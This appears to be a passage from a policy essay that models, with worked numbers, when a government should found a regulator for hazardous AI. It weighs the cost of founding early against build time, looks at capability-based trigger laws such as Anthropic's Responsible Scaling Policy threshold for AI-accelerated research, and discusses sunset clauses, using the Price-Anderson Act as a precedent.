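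Suppose reactor-like AI arrives in T years and a regulator takes L years to build. If the government waits until the AI arrives to start building, the public goes unprotected for L years. If it starts now, the regulator is ready on time when T is at least L, and is otherwise L − T years late. Starting now therefore avoids T or L unprotected years, whichever is smaller, but it also means paying for T extra years of regulation.

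Let c be the yearly cost of the regulator, including the burden on companies and customers. Let h be the loss society should expect each year from the technology without a regulator, and e the share of that loss the regulator would prevent. Founding the regulator now is better than waiting for arrival if

cT < eh × min(T, L)

If c = 1, h = 10, e = 0.3 and L = 5, the regulator prevents losses of 3 a year once it is working.

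| Years until arrival (T) | Cost of founding now | Benefit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Found now |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | Found now |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | Equal |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | Wait |

The benefit stops growing after five years, because being ready early adds nothing, but the cost keeps rising. If the technology is 20 years away, it is best to found the regulator in 15 years, at a cost of 5 and with a benefit of 15. In general, if the regulator is worth having, the best time to found it is L years before the technology arrives, where L is the number of years it takes to build. Nobody can observe that date, because it depends on when the technology will arrive.

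The forecasts lead to opposite conclusions about whether to found the regulator now. If the hazard arrives in about a year, which the AI Futures Project considers possible, founding it now has a cost of 1 and a gain of 3. If the hazard arrives in 2050, the cost is 24 and the gain is 15.

Averaging the forecasts does not solve the problem. Suppose the technology is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 20. A government that planned for the average, 11 years, would found the regulator now, expecting a benefit of 15 at a cost of 11. But the benefit is only 6 if the technology arrives in 2 years, and it is still 15 if the technology arrives in 20. The expected benefit is therefore 10.5, slightly less than the expected cost of 11. With these numbers, founding the regulator now is worthwhile only if the early date is more than about 56 percent likely.

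### What would change the answer

Bad early rules raise c. If they double it to 2, founding the regulator now is still worthwhile when the technology is 2 years away, but the break-even point falls from 15 years to 7.5. If c is above 3, the regulator costs more than it prevents even when it is needed, so no founding date is worthwhile.

An ineffective regulator has the same problem. If it prevents only 10 percent of the loss instead of 30, its benefit is 1 a year, the same as its cost, so a government would do as well without it.

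Lock-in could do more damage than either. Suppose the technology arrives in 2 years, and a regulator founded now writes poor rules that prevent 20 percent of the loss, while one founded on arrival would write better ones that prevent 30 percent. The early regulator is ahead by 2 when the later one would have opened. After that, society loses 1 a year compared with waiting, so the advantage is gone within two years unless somebody corrects the rules.

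The size of the possible loss matters more than any of these. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing £1 trillion is an expected loss of £1 billion a year. A body that prevented a tenth of that loss would save £100 million a year, well over the AI Security Institute's budget. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in a million would expect the same body to save £100,000 a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think such probabilities are too uncertain to use, while the AI Futures Project thinks they are alarmingly high. Calculating lead times won't settle that disagreement.

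Waiting for reactor-like AI to arrive also assumes that somebody will notice when it does. If officials without technical staff took two years to recognise the hazard, they would found the regulator two years later. Founding it now would then prevent another 6 in losses for an extra cost of 2, and the break-even point would rise from 15 years to 19.

If the hazard is already here, as it may be in cybersecurity, T is zero, and each further year of delay saves 1 and loses 3.

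A small research body avoids much of this gamble. Suppose it costs 0.1 a year, and each year of its work shortens the time later needed to build a full regulator by one year, to a minimum of two years. That minimum is plausible given the precedents of the AEC and the HFEA.

| Years until arrival | Full regulator now: cost and benefit | Research body now: cost and benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 6 | 0.2 and 6 |
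| 5 | 5 and 15 | 0.5 and 9 |
| 20 | 20 and 15 | 2 and 9 |

The full regulator does better only if the technology arrives at about the right time for it. The research body is worth having in all three cases, but it shortens the wait for a regulator only if the legislature acts quickly when the hazard appears, which legislatures often fail to do.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

A trigger rule deals with that delay. Congress could now pass a licensing law that applied only once a model reached a stated capability, as Britain's 14-day limit did for embryos. Companies would pay almost nothing before then, and Congress would not have to negotiate a law during an emergency.

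The trigger has to come before the danger, because the regulator still needs time to prepare. If a capability doubles every d months and the regulator needs L months, the threshold should be

danger level ÷ 2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a regulator that takes 20 months to build would have to set its trigger at about 1/47 of the dangerous level. One that takes nine months could set it at about 1/6 and would raise far fewer false alarms, which is another reason to hire staff early. The formula works only if officials know which capability is dangerous and at what level, and task length is at best a rough guide to that.

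Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments, already has a trigger with two conditions, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). First, progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or the company must expect it to be. Second, the increase must plausibly be due to AI. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

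In August Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who has colleagues at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. The most precise figure, from Anthropic's index of capabilities, was an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

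A court would struggle to apply a legal trigger written this way. If the estimate is 1.9, the rule does not apply, even though the true figure could easily be above 2. A better law would specify what happens when the evidence is unclear, for example that the duties apply if the upper end of the interval passes the threshold. Some companies would then face duties too soon, which is tolerable if they must improve security but much less so if they must stop work. The law would also need an examiner from whom the company could not withhold evidence. OpenAI has said that governments should require laboratories to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research, which would be part of a solution.

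### Laws that expire

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, limits the cost of founding a regulator too early. In the case where the technology is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 20, suppose the full regulator has a three-year term. If the technology arrives early, Congress renews the term, and the cost is still 2 and the benefit 6. If there is no sign of it after three years, Congress lets the regulator close, at a cost of 3 instead of 20. The expected cost falls from 11 to 2.5 and the expected benefit from 10.5 to 3, so founding the regulator now becomes slightly better than waiting.

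This depends on Congress being able to tell after three years whether the hazard is near, and being willing to shut down an agency that has acquired staff and allies. A discouraging precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which was meant to last ten years, on the assumption that private insurers would then know enough about reactors to take over. Congress has kept renewing it, most recently in 2024, when it extended the act through 2065.

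The renewals did give Congress chances to improve the law. In 1975 it began to replace the government's promise to pay for a large accident with payments from reactor owners, which later gave utilities a financial reason to monitor one another's safety. An expiry date may be more useful for forcing a legislature to reconsider a regulator's terms than for abolishing the regulator.
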